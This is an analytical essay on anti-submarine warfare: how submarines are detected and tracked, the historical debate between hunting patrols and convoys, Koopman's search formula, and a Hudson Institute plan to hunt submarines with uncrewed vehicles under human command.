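# Offensive anti-submarine warfare with uncrewed systems, and the division between human command and machine control

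## What is anti-submarine warfare, and how is it done today?

Anti-submarine warfare (ASW) is the part of naval warfare that deals with finding, tracking, hindering or destroying submarines. Its purpose is to stop submarines from carrying out their missions, such as sinking ships, cutting supply routes or firing missiles at targets ashore. Sinking a submarine achieves this, but so does forcing it to hide for its whole patrol. Navies call ASW defensive when it protects particular ships, routes or areas, and offensive when it seeks out submarines in or near their home waters, or at straits they must pass through.

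Crewed ships, aircraft and submarines now do most anti-submarine work. *Sustaining the Undersea Advantage*, a 2020 plan from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, would give most of the searching and following to uncrewed vehicles and move the effort towards the opponent's home waters. People would approve the search plans and direct the attacks, while software ran the search. How sensible this plan is depends largely on what hunting a submarine requires.

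Navies practise anti-submarine warfare because submarines give their owners such a large advantage. Cote (2003), in *The Third Battle*, a history of the American contest with Soviet submarines, calls them the weapon of choice for weaker naval powers that want to contest a stronger one's control of the sea. A small submarine can approach a large warship unseen and strike it below the waterline. Strong navies have also relied on submarines since the middle of the twentieth century, to hunt other submarines and to carry missiles.

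### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, including radar, very close to the surface. Only very low frequencies reach even tens of metres down. Light doesn't travel much farther. *Undersea Warfare in the 21st Century* (Andrade Santos, 2026), a survey for the European army organisation Finabel, reports that laser sensors can now detect changes of less than a centimetre in a submarine's wake, but only to a depth of 200 metres. Aircraft also carry magnetic detectors, which sense the disturbance a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field, but these work only at close range.

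That leaves sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second and can cross whole ocean basins. Sound travels faster in warmer water and under higher pressure, and its path curves towards water where it travels more slowly. Where the sun has warmed the upper layer and the temperature drops sharply beneath it, sound from a ship's sonar bends downwards, leaving a shadow zone where a nearby submarine can go undetected. Deeper down, the temperature steadies and the rising pressure makes sound travel faster, so the path curves back up, sometimes reaching the surface again tens of kilometres away. A ship may therefore detect a submarine at fifty kilometres but miss the same one at fifteen. Crews have to measure conditions in the water to work out where their sonar can detect a submarine.

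The boat's own noise depends largely on what drives it. A diesel-electric submarine runs its engine on the surface, or just below it through a snorkel (a mast that draws in air), to charge batteries for travel underwater. On battery it is very quiet. In *The Emerging Era in Undersea Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank, Clark recounts that navies after the Second World War could not hear such boats on battery power, and that a snorkelling boat was either masked by surface noise or sounded like an ordinary diesel ship. The diesel-electric submarine's weakness is endurance, because it must eventually come up for air. Air-independent propulsion, an engine or fuel cell that needs no outside air, lets a non-nuclear boat stay under much longer, though usually at low speed.

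Nuclear-powered submarines need no air for their engines. The attack submarine (SSN) hunts ships and other submarines. The ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) carries long-range nuclear missiles and tries to stay hidden, so that its owner can still retaliate after a surprise attack. But a reactor and its steam plant make continuous noise, and the US Navy discovered early in the Cold War that it could hear this noise at long range. Clark writes that American forces used this to trail Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. The advantage began to shrink in the mid-1970s, after John Walker's spy ring had told the Soviet Union how easily its submarines could be heard. Later Soviet designs, including the Akula class, were nearly as quiet as American submarines of the time.

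Andrade Santos reports that the range of passive sonar against the quietest submarines has fallen from several kilometres to hundreds of metres, while active sonar still reaches a few kilometres. These are round figures from a survey of other people's work, and actual ranges vary from sea to sea because of how sound bends. They still show how small an area of ocean one sensor may cover.

### Listening and pinging

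Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the noise of machinery, propellers and water flowing over a hull. Processors split the noise into frequencies to look for the steady tones that machinery gives off. This gives the submarine's direction but not its distance. To find the distance, operators cross bearings from two places, or change a single ship's course and measure how the bearing shifts. Passive sonar emits nothing, so it gives the submarine no warning. CIMSEC, an online forum on maritime security, describes it as the preferred tool for localising and tracking.

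Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after ten seconds, the sound has covered 15 kilometres there and back, and the target is 7.5 kilometres away. This method can detect even a silent submarine. But the sound weakens on both the outward and return legs, and the submarine needs to hear only the outward one, so it usually detects the searching ship first. According to Clark, most active sonars on ships and submarines transmit between 1,000 and 10,000 hertz. Lower frequencies carry further but give a less precise bearing and range.

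In multistatic sonar, one ship or buoy sends a pulse and several silent receivers elsewhere pick up the echoes. The delay at each receiver gives the total distance from transmitter to submarine to receiver, which places the submarine on an ellipse with the transmitter and that receiver as its foci. A second receiver gives another ellipse, and the submarine lies where the two cross. Only the transmitter reveals its position. Without knowing where the receivers are, the submarine's captain cannot tell which way to turn to return the weakest echo.

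Navies put these sensors in several places. A towed array is a long line of hydrophones that a ship or submarine drags far behind it, away from its own engine noise and, if need be, below the warm surface layer. An interviewee in Forces News' *Bolster our capability or risk seeing Russia dominate GIUK Gap* complains that British destroyers carry active sonar but no towed array, and that the number of frigates with arrays is falling. Sonobuoys are small expendable floats that aircraft drop in patterns. Each lowers a hydrophone or a small active sonar and radios what it picks up to the aircraft. Seabed arrays are fixed lines of hydrophones with cables to shore. The best known is the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), which the US Navy laid off its own coast and at the passages between Soviet ports and the open ocean.

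### From a cue to an attack

Andrade Santos divides ASW into detection, tracking and engagement. Dividing it into six steps shows more clearly where hunts fail, because each step must produce a result that the next can use.

Cueing gives searchers a reason to look in a particular place at a particular time. The cue may come from a satellite picture of an empty berth, other intelligence, or a seabed array, and it must narrow the search to a manageable area, which is difficult. At its peak, SOSUS could place a submarine within a radius of about 97 kilometres, according to Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cited by Andrade Santos. A circle of that radius covers some 29,600 square kilometres, nearly the area of Belgium. The search area also grows as the submarine moves. If the submarine can make 20 knots and an aircraft needs two hours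 to arrive, the radius grows to about 171 kilometres and the area triples.

Detection means that a sensor picks up a signal that stands out from the background. The result is a contact, which is a bearing or rough position with a time attached. Classification means working out what the contact is, since whales, wrecks, fishing boats and merchant ships all produce contacts. The identification must be firm enough to justify committing scarce aircraft and buoys, and eventually weapons. Classification still relies heavily on trained people. Andrade Santos notes that active sonar cannot classify an echo without a practised interpreter, and that passive sonar cannot reliably tell an SSBN from a non-nuclear submarine.

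Localisation turns a classified contact into a position, course, speed and depth. Analysts often use Bayesian search to do this. They generate a large number of possible paths for the submarine, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities with every new piece of evidence, including searches that find nothing. Suppose there are only two possible paths, each with probability 0.5, and an aircraft searches the first with a sensor that would detect a submarine there four times in five, but finds nothing. The first path's weight falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while the second's stays at 0.5. Rescaled to add up to one, the probabilities are about 0.17 and 0.83, so the crew has reason to search the second path next.

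Tracking keeps that estimate current for hours or weeks, so that an armed ship or aircraft can approach whenever a commander wants it to. Trailing means tracking a submarine by following it at close range. The last step, attack, requires a position accurate enough for the weapon's own seeker to find the target. The usual weapons are lightweight torpedoes from aircraft and ships, heavyweight torpedoes from submarines, mines and, less often, depth charges. If any step fails, the hunters have to return to an earlier one, and sometimes they have to wait for another cue.

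### The crewed method and its cost

In the current American method, as the Hudson Institute describes it, seabed arrays or surveillance ships with long towed arrays first detect and follow a submarine. Several maritime patrol aircraft and destroyers then take over tracking each submarine, and they may hand it over to a nuclear-powered attack submarine (SSN) for long-term tracking. European navies use frigates instead of destroyers. The SSN takes over last because surface ships are worse at following submarines and non-nuclear submarines lack the endurance. Evidence to the UK Parliament likewise describes the submarine as the key platform for delivering weapons against another submarine.

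The method works when few submarines are at sea. Kaushal, cited by Andrade Santos, estimates that continuous coverage of one submarine passing through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom would take 12 to 14 patrol aircraft at full readiness, with no interference in the air. A separate 2023 estimate, also cited by Andrade Santos, puts the cost of the aircraft-based approach there at about 58 million euros a month. The Hudson Institute concludes that the method would break down if an opponent sent out many submarines at once, because aircraft, destroyers and sonobuoys would all run short. Its analysts were arguing for a replacement and had reason to stress the weakness, but Kaushal's estimate supports their conclusion, and he is not keen on doing without crews. In RUSI's *Drones, frigates... How the Royal Navy wants to ban Russian submarines*, he says that tracking a target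 at long range still requires crewed frigates and patrol aircraft.

An operation that Britain and Norway disclosed in April 2026 illustrates the effort involved. According to High North News' *United Kingdom and Norway Uncovered Russian Submarine Operation*, the allies first detected an Akula-class attack submarine as it sailed from the Kola Peninsula, in Russia's far north-west, into international waters. Around the same time, they found two special-purpose submarines of Russia's Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research, known as GUGI, near undersea cables and pipelines. The British government described the Akula as a distraction in *UK exposes covert Russian submarine operation in and around UK waters*. Britain sent the frigate HMS St Albans, the tanker RFA Tidespring, Merlin helicopters and P-8 patrol aircraft to drop sonobuoys and keep watch day and night. Norway added a frigate and a P-8,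 according to the Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Statement from Defence Minister Tore O. Sandvik regarding Russian patrols* (2026).

In *Defence Secretary No9 speech* (2026), John Healey, the British defence secretary, said that tracking three Russian submarines took more than a month, over 450 flying hours, several thousand nautical miles of sailing by the frigate, and 500 British personnel. Spread over thirty days, 450 hours is fifteen hours of flying a day for all British aircraft combined. The round-the-clock tracking must therefore have relied heavily on the frigates and on allied aircraft. The operation was also easy in some respects, because nobody contested the airspace and the hunters didn't need to stay hidden. They wanted the Russian crews to know they were being followed.

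The figures come from the British government, which had an interest in showing that its forces had done well. *UK says it deployed military to deter Russian submarines from attack* (Muvija M and Demony, 2026) reports that Healey was answering criticism from President Trump over Britain's part in the war in Iran, and that he argued that sending every asset to the Middle East would not have served the national interest. A frigate that follows a submarine for a month is not available for anything else. The article adds that the submarines stayed outside British territorial waters and that Healey saw no sign of damage to cables or pipelines. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *NATO allies foil Russian subsea cable sabotage plot*, relies on two unnamed Western officials. It places the encounter near Svalbard, in the Arctic, and says that American forces took part and that the Russians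 were rehearsing the use of a new device against cables.

### Who decides and who steers

In that operation, people made the decisions and also did most of the watching and steering. Any plan to give some of these tasks to machines needs a separate term for each task.

Command is the authority to set aims, accept risk and order action, together with responsibility for the result. Healey exercised command when he sent forces to track and deter the submarines. Control is the work of directing and adjusting forces so that they carry out the order, for instance by choosing where to drop the next line of sonobuoys. Engagement authority is the right to order the use of a weapon against a particular target. A crew can track a submarine accurately for weeks without this authority, as British and Norwegian crews presumably did in peacetime.

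Two further terms describe how closely a person supervises a machine. With a human in the loop, the machine needs a person's approval for each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. The same vehicle can work under both rules, choosing its own search path while an operator watches but waiting for permission to attack. The difference matters most when the operator does not respond, because of overwork or a failed radio link. The machine then holds its torpedo if the human is in the loop, but releases it if the human is on the loop.

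## What separates offensive from defensive anti-submarine warfare, and which has worked?

The plan to hunt submarines with uncrewed vehicles would also move the hunt towards the ports and straits that submarines leave through. Navies tried this with crewed ships and aircraft in both World Wars and the Cold War. Their officers argued for decades over whether it worked better than guarding convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing together under escort. They disagreed partly about the facts and partly because people meant different things by "offensive".

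### What "offensive" can mean

"Offensive" anti-submarine warfare can mean hunting near the submarines' home waters. It can also mean hunting to wear down the enemy's submarine force or spoil its future patrols, rather than to save one particular convoy. Sometimes it means only that the hunters use weapons instead of just following the submarine. *Offensive Search*, a chapter by Sternhell and Thorndike, defines the term by purpose. It comes from an American report on Second World War operations research, the use of mathematics and field data to improve military operations. Sternhell and Thorndike call measures defensive if they deal with submarines that may be dangerous within minutes or hours, and offensive if they deal with submarines that may be dangerous later. They admit that the line is blurred, since an escort that sinks an attacker also removes it from every later battle.

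An operation is often offensive in one of these senses and defensive in another. Admiral William Sims, who commanded American naval forces in Europe in the First World War, called convoy an offensive measure because U-boats (German submarines) would have to meet warships to reach merchant ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Escort Convoy Still Only Way* quotes his reasoning with approval. An escort is defensive in place, because it stays beside its convoy, but it uses weapons. The American crews who trailed Soviet submarines in the Cold War were offensive in place, because they went forward to the passages near Soviet waters, but they never fired.

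The claim that hunters find more submarines near a strait than in mid-ocean concerns only place. The claim that hunting can wear down an enemy fleet also concerns purpose and weapons, because the hunters must sink submarines faster than the enemy builds them. A third claim is that forward hunting keeps submarines from carrying out their missions. This requires the right place and a threat of attack that submarine crews believe, but not many sinkings. Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support another. For example, successful tracking in peacetime shows that hunters can find submarines near the submarines' bases, but not that the hunters would survive there in a war.

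### Hunting patrols and convoys

In the first years of the First World War, most merchant ships sailed alone, and the Allies sent warships out to look for U-boats. The American naval historian Alfred Thayer Mahan had already compared this kind of hunting to looking for a needle in a haystack. Heavy losses eventually forced the Allies to adopt convoys in 1917. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, merchant losses then dwindled and U-boat losses rose sharply. *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) treats the dispute of those years as one over how to measure success. Admirals who wanted to sink the most U-boats would send their warships hunting, while those who wanted to save the most merchant ships would use them as escorts. If the Naval Institute's account is right, convoy did better by both measures, but it wasn't the only cause of the higher U-boat losses, since mines and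 depth charges also became plentiful in 1917 and 1918.

Britain tried hunting submarines again as soon as the next war began. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, thought convoy too defensive and pressed for groups of warships and aircraft to sweep the waters west of Britain. The aircraft carrier HMS Courageous went out on such a hunt with only a few escorts. On 17 September 1939 the submarine U-29 got past the escorts, whose sonar failed to detect it, and sank the carrier. The escorts counterattacked and claimed to have destroyed U-29, but it got home. The navy then stopped using its large carriers to hunt submarines.

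The loss of one carrier shows that hunting submarines was dangerous, but not whether it was effective. Figures from *Offensive Search* show that a group of ships had little chance of finding a submarine without a good idea of where to look. A ship using sonar could search about 15 square miles an hour, so five ships needed about six days to cover a square 100 miles on each side, and by then any submarine could have left. A radar aircraft could cover the same square in four hours, but it could find only submarines on the surface.

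Sailing in convoy was not enough to protect ships either. In three days of October 1940, U-boats attacking at night on the surface sank 38 ships from three convoys and lost no boats. The escorts had trained to find submerged submarines with sonar and had no radar to find surfaced ones. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Britain was also still putting considerable effort into patrols far from the convoys, with little success.

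The American coast in 1942 is closer to an experiment, because convoys began there partway through the year. From January to April, most ships there sailed alone, and U-boats sank 198 of them for the loss of one boat. No more than twelve U-boats were at work at any one time. When the United States introduced convoys along its east coast, the heavy losses there stopped by May. But the U-boats then moved to the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico, which had no convoys until July, and went on sinking ships there, so the convoys had shifted part of the danger to unprotected ships.

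In 1943 American commanders still disagreed about whether to hunt U-boats or escort convoys. The Army Air Forces called convoying inefficient and wanted their aircraft to search for U-boats wherever they might be. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, thought convoys were both the best protection and the most attractive bait. King won, and the army traded its specially equipped anti-submarine bombers to the navy for an equal number of ordinary ones.

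By that time the battle in the Atlantic had turned. In the first twenty days of March 1943 the Allies lost 97 ships. In the following weeks they reinforced the convoys with extra escort groups, small aircraft carriers and long-range aircraft. In May, 32 U-boats opposed convoy SC-130, sank no ships and lost five of their own. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, withdrew them from the North Atlantic on 24 May. The Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* counts 193 U-boats sunk in the first 44 months of the war and 100 in the next three.

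### The Bay of Biscay

The best-documented offensive campaign coincided with these convoy battles. U-boats based in occupied France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic, and British aircraft patrolled a belt of the bay too wide for a U-boat to cross without surfacing. Even a boat that stayed submerged as much as possible had to spend about thirteen hours on the surface recharging its batteries while crossing.

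From June 1942 a few of the aircraft carried both radar and a powerful searchlight for attacks at night. Between June and September the patrols flew about 3,400 hours a month, and their sightings equalled 43% of U-boat crossings. The Germans then fitted a receiver called Metox, which warned crews of an approaching radar. From October to January the patrols flew more hours, yet the ratio of sightings to crossings fell to 13%. Sternhell and Thorndike attribute most of the drop to the receivers and some to winter weather. New radar on a wavelength that Metox couldn't detect raised the ratio to 60% between February and July 1943, and in June and July there were more sightings than crossings.

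McCue counts 104,080 hours of flying in the Bay and 44 U-boats sunk in 1942 and 1943, or nearly 2,400 flying hours for each sinking. With maintenance included, each sinking took about 78,000 hours of labour, while building a U-boat took at least 250,000. By that measure the patrols were worthwhile. But their purpose was to save merchant ships, and the same aircraft could have flown over convoys instead.

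The wartime American analysts Philip Morse and George Kimball compared the possible uses of aircraft in the second half of 1942. The table gives their estimates as McCue reports them. Where it shows a range, the higher figure is McCue's recalculation using Sternhell and Thorndike's higher estimate of how many ships a U-boat sank each month.

| Use of aircraft | Merchant ships saved per 100 sorties |
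|---|---|
| Escorting convoys known to be under threat | 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 5 to 10 |
| Escorting convoys without knowing which are under threat | 3 |
| Bombing the U-boat ports | 1 to 2 |

Convoy escort appears first and third in this table because its value depended on knowing which convoys the U-boats were about to attack. Morse and Kimball estimated that without this knowledge, nine-tenths of the flying was wasted. The table therefore supports neither attack nor defence in general. Aircraft did best over a convoy known to be in danger, but when nobody knew which convoy that was, they did better over the Bay, where U-boats were sure to pass. The estimates leave out aircraft losses, which would make the bombing of ports look even worse.

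The length of the war mattered as well. *Offensive Search* uses an imaginary case in which an enemy has 100 submarines, keeps half of them at sea and builds five a month, while surface ships sink a tenth of those at sea each month. Forty aircraft then begin to sight every submarine that crosses a transit area, and one sighting in ten leads to a sinking. The submarine force shrinks to 50 boats, when ships and aircraft each sink two and a half a month, together matching the enemy's construction, and merchant losses have halved. Used as escorts, the same aircraft would cut losses by about 65% if they could cover every threatened convoy, or about 30% with the partial cover possible in the North Atlantic. But the offensive takes more than thirty months to have nearly its full effect. In a six-month war, it would reduce the average number of submarines by only about 10%, while escorts protect ships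 from the first day.

The Bay campaign also depended on the U-boats' need to surface for air, a weakness that most of today's larger submarines share only in part or not at all. By the same chapter's estimates, snorkels cut the width of sea that an aircraft could search for U-boats to between a tenth and a hundredth of what it had been.

### Sinking submarines or wasting their time

The Bay patrols may have protected more merchant ships by forcing U-boats to dive than by sinking 44 of them. McCue built a mathematical model of the U-boat campaign from 1942 to early 1944 and ran it with parts of the Allied effort removed. With the full Allied effort, U-boats in the model sink 1,703 merchant ships, compared with 1,650 in reality. They sink 145 more if there are no Bay patrols and they can cross on the surface, but only 26 more if there are no patrols and they still dive as though aircraft were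 overhead.

Most of the benefit came from making U-boats cross the Bay slowly underwater, which used up time they would have spent attacking ships. The figure of 26 probably overstates what the sinkings achieved, because the patrols in the model sink over 80 U-boats in the Bay, nearly twice the real number. Sinkings mattered less than one might expect because the French yards were so short of workers that a returning U-boat could wait months for repairs.

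Analysts call this effect virtual attrition. The submarine survives but becomes less useful. Clark notes that in both World Wars, shipping losses fell soon after navies began serious anti-submarine work, although they sank few submarines until late in each war. He infers that the navies succeeded by delaying submarines on their way to patrol areas, keeping them out of firing position and breaking up their joint attacks. A submarine is slow, has little means of defending itself and cannot quickly judge how dangerous an incoming weapon is, so even an attack that misses can make it run. The Hudson Institute uses the same history to argue for suppressing submarines with small weapons from uncrewed vehicles.

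Sinking the U-boats that served as tankers also reduced the time other U-boats could spend on patrol. Each tanker could refuel about ten boats at sea, which gave each boat another month on patrol and spared it two crossings of the Bay. Allied codebreakers could read German naval signals for most of 1943, and the Allies used this intelligence to find and sink the tankers. American hunter-killer groups, each built around a small escort carrier, did much of this work in the central Atlantic. In McCue's model, the Allies lose 484 fewer merchant ships if Germany has no tanker U-boats, a far larger effect than that of the Bay patrols. This figure overstates what the hunters achieved, since the tankers had already refuelled many boats before they were sunk. Still, the offensive worked, because the hunters knew where to find the tankers.

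Those who favour convoy can accept all of this and reply that escorts also delayed submarines and killed them. A U-boat commander lost only time by avoiding a hunting patrol, but if he avoided the convoys he also gave up his targets. McCue himself writes that U-boat losses on the high seas came almost entirely from encounters with convoy escorts. At the start of 1942 the escorts sank about one U-boat for every five merchant ships lost in convoy, and two years later they sank about four for every five.

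His model still seems to favour the Bay patrols, since the Allies lose 145 more ships without them and only 80 more without the convoy escorts. But this comparison understates the value of the escorts. The run without them leaves out their sinkings of U-boats but appears not to change the number of ships lost each time U-boats found a convoy. Losses in convoy rise only from about 320 to 344. U-boats that met an unescorted convoy would surely have done far more damage, as they did to the unescorted ships off the American coast.

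Virtual attrition is also hard to measure. Analysts can count sunken submarines in the records, but they have to infer attacks that never took place by comparison with another month, place or model. Merchant losses fell for reasons unrelated to harassment too, including the spread of convoys to new areas. The Bay offers the best evidence for the effect because the extra hours underwater, and the patrol time lost as a result, can be calculated from the known speeds of the boats.

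### Barriers and bastions in the Cold War

In the Cold War the US Navy returned to hunting submarines at passages, where its seabed arrays, aircraft and attack submarines formed what planners called barriers. McCue, writing as the Cold War ended, compared the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to the Bay of Biscay. The barriers had a good record while Soviet submarines were noisy. But nobody fired a weapon, so that record does not show how many submarines the barriers would have stopped in a war, or how long the aircraft and ships would have lasted under attack.

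When Soviet submarines became quieter, the US Navy could no longer count on following and sinking them all at the start of a war. Under its Maritime Strategy of the 1980s, it therefore sent attack submarines towards the bastions, the home waters where the Soviet Union kept its missile submarines, despite the risk that threatening nuclear forces might provoke their use. Clark describes the aim as making Soviet submarines less effective rather than sinking them. To protect the missile submarines, the Soviet navy had to keep its best attack submarines at home, away from American ships in the Atlantic and Pacific. It had fewer than ten as good as the American ones, and the United States could keep them there with a small part of its much larger force.

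If that is what happened, it was virtual attrition achieved with very few resources. But it is hard to show that the American deployments caused it. By then Soviet missiles could reach the United States from home waters, so the Soviet navy had a good reason to guard its bastions whether or not American submarines came near. Clark also expects that the approach would have stopped working once the Soviet Union had enough quiet submarines to guard the bastions and attack the American fleet at the same time, but the Cold War ended before that could happen.

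### Why the size of the search area matters

The campaigns that worked have something in common. In the Bay, around a threatened convoy, at a refuelling point or in a strait, the hunters had only a small area to search. Wartime analysts worked out how much this was worth. The mathematical theory of search began, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) recounts, in the US Navy's wartime research group on anti-submarine warfare. Bernard Koopman, one of its mathematicians, derived this formula for the probability P of finding a target:

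P = 1 − exp(−wvt/A)

Here w is the sweep width, the width of the strip of sea in which a passing searcher can be expected to detect a submarine. The searcher moves at speed v for time t, and A is the area that contains the submarine. The product wvt is the area the searcher sweeps, counting water again each time the searcher covers it.

The formula comes from dividing the searcher's path into n short pieces, each with a probability of wvt/(nA) of passing over the submarine. If the pieces are independent, the probability that they all miss is (1 − wvt/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−wvt/A) as n grows. P is one minus this limit. P rises quickly at first and then more slowly, because a searcher moving at random spends more and more of its time in water it has already covered.

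Suppose an uncrewed vehicle has a sweep width of 10 nautical miles and travels at 5 knots for 100 hours. It sweeps 5,000 square nautical miles. If the submarine could be anywhere in 100,000 square nautical miles, wvt/A is 0.05 and P is about 5%. If the submarine must be within 10,000 square nautical miles, wvt/A is 0.5 and P is about 39%. Reaching 39% in the larger area would take ten such vehicles, or one searching for 1,000 hours.

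This is why plans for offensive hunting favour choke points and depend heavily on cueing. At its best, SOSUS could place a submarine within a circle of about 8,600 square nautical miles, where the same vehicle would have about a 44% chance of finding it. The two-hour delay in the earlier example triples the area and reduces the chance to about 17%, even if the submarine then moves no farther.

*Modeling a Random Search* (Shubert, 1975) sets out the assumptions behind the formula: the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the separate parts of the searcher's path fall independently of one another, and the searcher detects everything within half the sweep width on either side of its path and nothing beyond. The formula as used here also treats the area as fixed and leaves out false contacts and any attempt by the submarine to escape.

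None of these assumptions is quite true. A commander who knows that some parts of the area are more likely than others to hold a submarine can search those first and find it sooner than the formula predicts. Real sonar has no sharp limit to its range, and it may miss a nearby submarine in a shadow zone. Shubert objects most to the assumption that path segments are independent, because a vehicle cannot jump from one part of the sea to another. He works out an alternative in which the searcher wanders along a line without jumping, and the average time to find a target grows roughly with the square of the line's length. In Koopman's formula it grows only in proportion to the area, so a large area could take even longer to search than the formula suggests. But a vehicle with a chart and a search plan is unlikely to wander like that. Evidence from real operations also supports the formula, since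 McCue found that treating the Bay patrols as a random search came close to their actual rate of sightings.

The submarine's own behaviour is a bigger problem for forward hunting. Sweep width depends partly on how the hunted crew behaves, as the Metox receivers showed. In American patrols off Morocco, aircraft made only 6% of the contacts analysts expected within 200 miles of shore, compared with 33% between 400 and 600 miles out. Sternhell and Thorndike think the U-boats were more careful where they expected aircraft. A submarine captain entering a strait will expect hunters too, so a choke point may reduce the sweep width (w) as well as the search area (A). The gain from the smaller area in the example above would then be less than tenfold, though it could still be large.

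The wartime figures for cueing are easier to interpret. Around Trinidad, aircraft following up a recent contact needed 125 flying hours to find a submarine, compared with 342 hours on routine patrol. Pairs of ships that lost a U-boat after an attack found it again in 53% of cases when they resumed searching within about 22 minutes, and in 25% when they took about 90 minutes. Searching for longer makes up for only part of such a delay, because the area where the submarine could be keeps growing during the search. A slow uncrewed vehicle therefore needs to be close to the submarine's route before the cue arrives.

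## How would uncrewed systems find, follow and attack submarines?

*Sustaining the Undersea Advantage*, a 2020 Hudson Institute report by Bryan Clark, Seth Cropsey and Timothy Walton, contains the fullest published plan for stationing uncrewed vehicles along submarines' routes. The plan keeps the usual order of cueing, tracking, trailing and attack, but leaves crewed ships and aircraft only the short tasks that need skilled people.

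### Why the crewed method might collapse

The plan starts from the number of submarines that might sail at once. Hudson Institute's *Weekend Reads* (2020), a newsletter summarizing the report, lists 65 to 70 Chinese submarines and 58 Russian ones, and predicts that China will double its nuclear-powered fleet within a decade. Kaushal estimates that one submarine requires 12 to 14 patrol aircraft, so ten would require 120 to 140 if the number rose in proportion.

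In a 2020 Defense News article that the Hudson Institute republished, Clark compares the present method of hunting submarines to "little kid soccer" because several ships and aircraft converge on each one. Once crewed forces ran short, commanders would have to stop hunting submarines near the opponent's coast and gather the remaining forces around aircraft carriers and other valuable ships.

Relying on defence is also less promising than it was in 1943, when a U-boat had to come within torpedo range of a convoy, and therefore close to the escorts. According to the Hudson Institute newsletter, defenders may now have to defeat attack submarines up to 1,000 nautical miles from their targets. A circle of that radius covers about 3.1 million square nautical miles. The vehicle in the earlier example sweeps 5,000 square nautical miles in 100 hours, so it would have less than one chance in 600 of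 finding a submarine there in that time.

Crewed forces can hunt submarines at choke points, at great cost, and can defend the water around their own ships. According to the newsletter, they have almost no capacity in the ocean between those areas. This is a good argument for meeting submarines early. Whether uncrewed vehicles can do so depends on how well they perform each step of the hunt.

### Following one submarine

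Suppose a Russian attack submarine sails for the Greenland–Iceland–UK gap. A satellite might photograph it leaving port or pick up its radio or radar signals. At the gap, fixed arrays and movable sonars on the seabed would listen for it. Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) and very large uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) would tow passive arrays across its likely routes. Software would look for the tones of submarine machinery among other ocean noise.

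A medium USV would then take over the tracking. The Congressional Research Service (2020) describes this class as 45 to 190 feet long and displacing roughly 500 tons. The USV would tow passive or active sonar. If the submarine was too quiet to hear, the USV would serve as the transmitter in a multistatic search. Transmitting would reveal its position, but there would be no crew on board to put at risk.

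Uncrewed aircraft (UAVs) such as the MQ-9B SeaGuardian would help by dropping sonobuoys, using radar to search for masts, and listening for radio signals. The radar would be most useful against diesel-electric boats, because they have to snorkel.

The plan in wartime is to attack submarines before they get through the choke point. But an opponent might send them to sea before starting a war, so the Hudson Institute also wants medium USVs and UAVs to trail submarines in the open ocean. These vehicles would keep track of roughly where each submarine was instead of staying close behind it as an attack submarine would. If war came, nearby forces could attack quickly, and forces defending the homeland would know where to look.

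Speed is one difficulty with this. *Techno-economic modelling of fleet architectures for undersea surveillance* (Milledge, Pradhan and Shukla, 2026) describes a computer model of future Australian fleets. It gives the experimental American USV Sea Hunter a cruising speed of 15 knots and a towed array that detects submarines at 37.8 nautical miles. A submarine making 20 knots would gain five nautical miles an hour and leave that range in under eight hours. The submarine would be noisier at that speed, and a UAV or another vessel ahead might find it again, but a single USV could not be sure of keeping up.

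Endurance is another problem. In the same model, Sea Hunter can run for 684 hours, or 28.5 days. If its patrol area were 2,000 nautical miles from port, it would spend about 267 of those hours travelling and 417 on patrol. Keeping one vessel always on patrol would take about two vessels, allowing for refuelling and repairs. Repairs may be the bigger problem, since a fault that a sailor could fix in an hour might end an uncrewed vessel's patrol. Heavy seas, which are common in the northern gap in winter, would also slow small vessels and raise the background noise.

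The opponent would also interfere with the vehicles. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In wartime an opponent could sink any vehicles it found. Such losses would be acceptable under the plan because the vehicles are relatively cheap and carry no one. The plan also keeps crewed patrol aircraft out of heavily contested airspace and moves their operators to ships or mobile ground stations. The UAVs would still have to fly in that airspace to drop sonobuoys and relay messages, and they are slow and easy to see on radar.

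Decoys could waste the hunters' time without destroying anything. A UUV that imitated a submarine's noise might lead several USVs away from the real one. The Defense Science Board's *Next-Generation Unmanned Undersea Systems* (2016), a report by advisers to the Pentagon, proposes deception as one of the missions for American UUVs. China and Russia are adding large UUVs to their fleets and could use them in the same way.

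### Suppression with small weapons

When a commander orders an attack, the plan prioritizes suppressing the submarine over sinking it. UAVs would drop small torpedoes or depth bombs, and USVs could launch similar weapons from a short distance. Small weapons suit these vehicles because each vehicle can carry several and a navy can afford a large stock. They are less likely than heavy torpedoes to sink a submarine, but they can force it to evade, or damage it so that it is easier to follow. According to Clark, even failed attacks in earlier wars sometimes made a submarine easier to detect.

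The Hudson Institute also expects repeated attacks to raise the chance of destroying the submarine. If the attacks are independent and each has probability p of success, the probability that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative 5% chance per attack, ten attacks have about a 40% chance of at least one success. The hunters can make ten attacks only if they keep finding the submarine.

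The small warhead is also a problem for suppression, because a captain who believes that a weapon cannot sink the boat may carry on with the mission. Clark's point that crews cannot quickly judge an incoming weapon probably holds for the first few attacks. But after some weeks, enough boats might have returned with minor damage for their navy to conclude that the weapons are unlikely to sink them. The attacker would probably need to use some heavier weapons among the small ones to keep captains afraid of an attack.

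Long-range missiles are a more serious reason to doubt that UAV patrols would prevent submarine attacks. The Bay of Biscay patrols worked mainly by using up the U-boats' time. A submarine with long-range missiles may need only a target's position and a short undisturbed period to fire, so it could spend most of the day evading UAVs and still attack.

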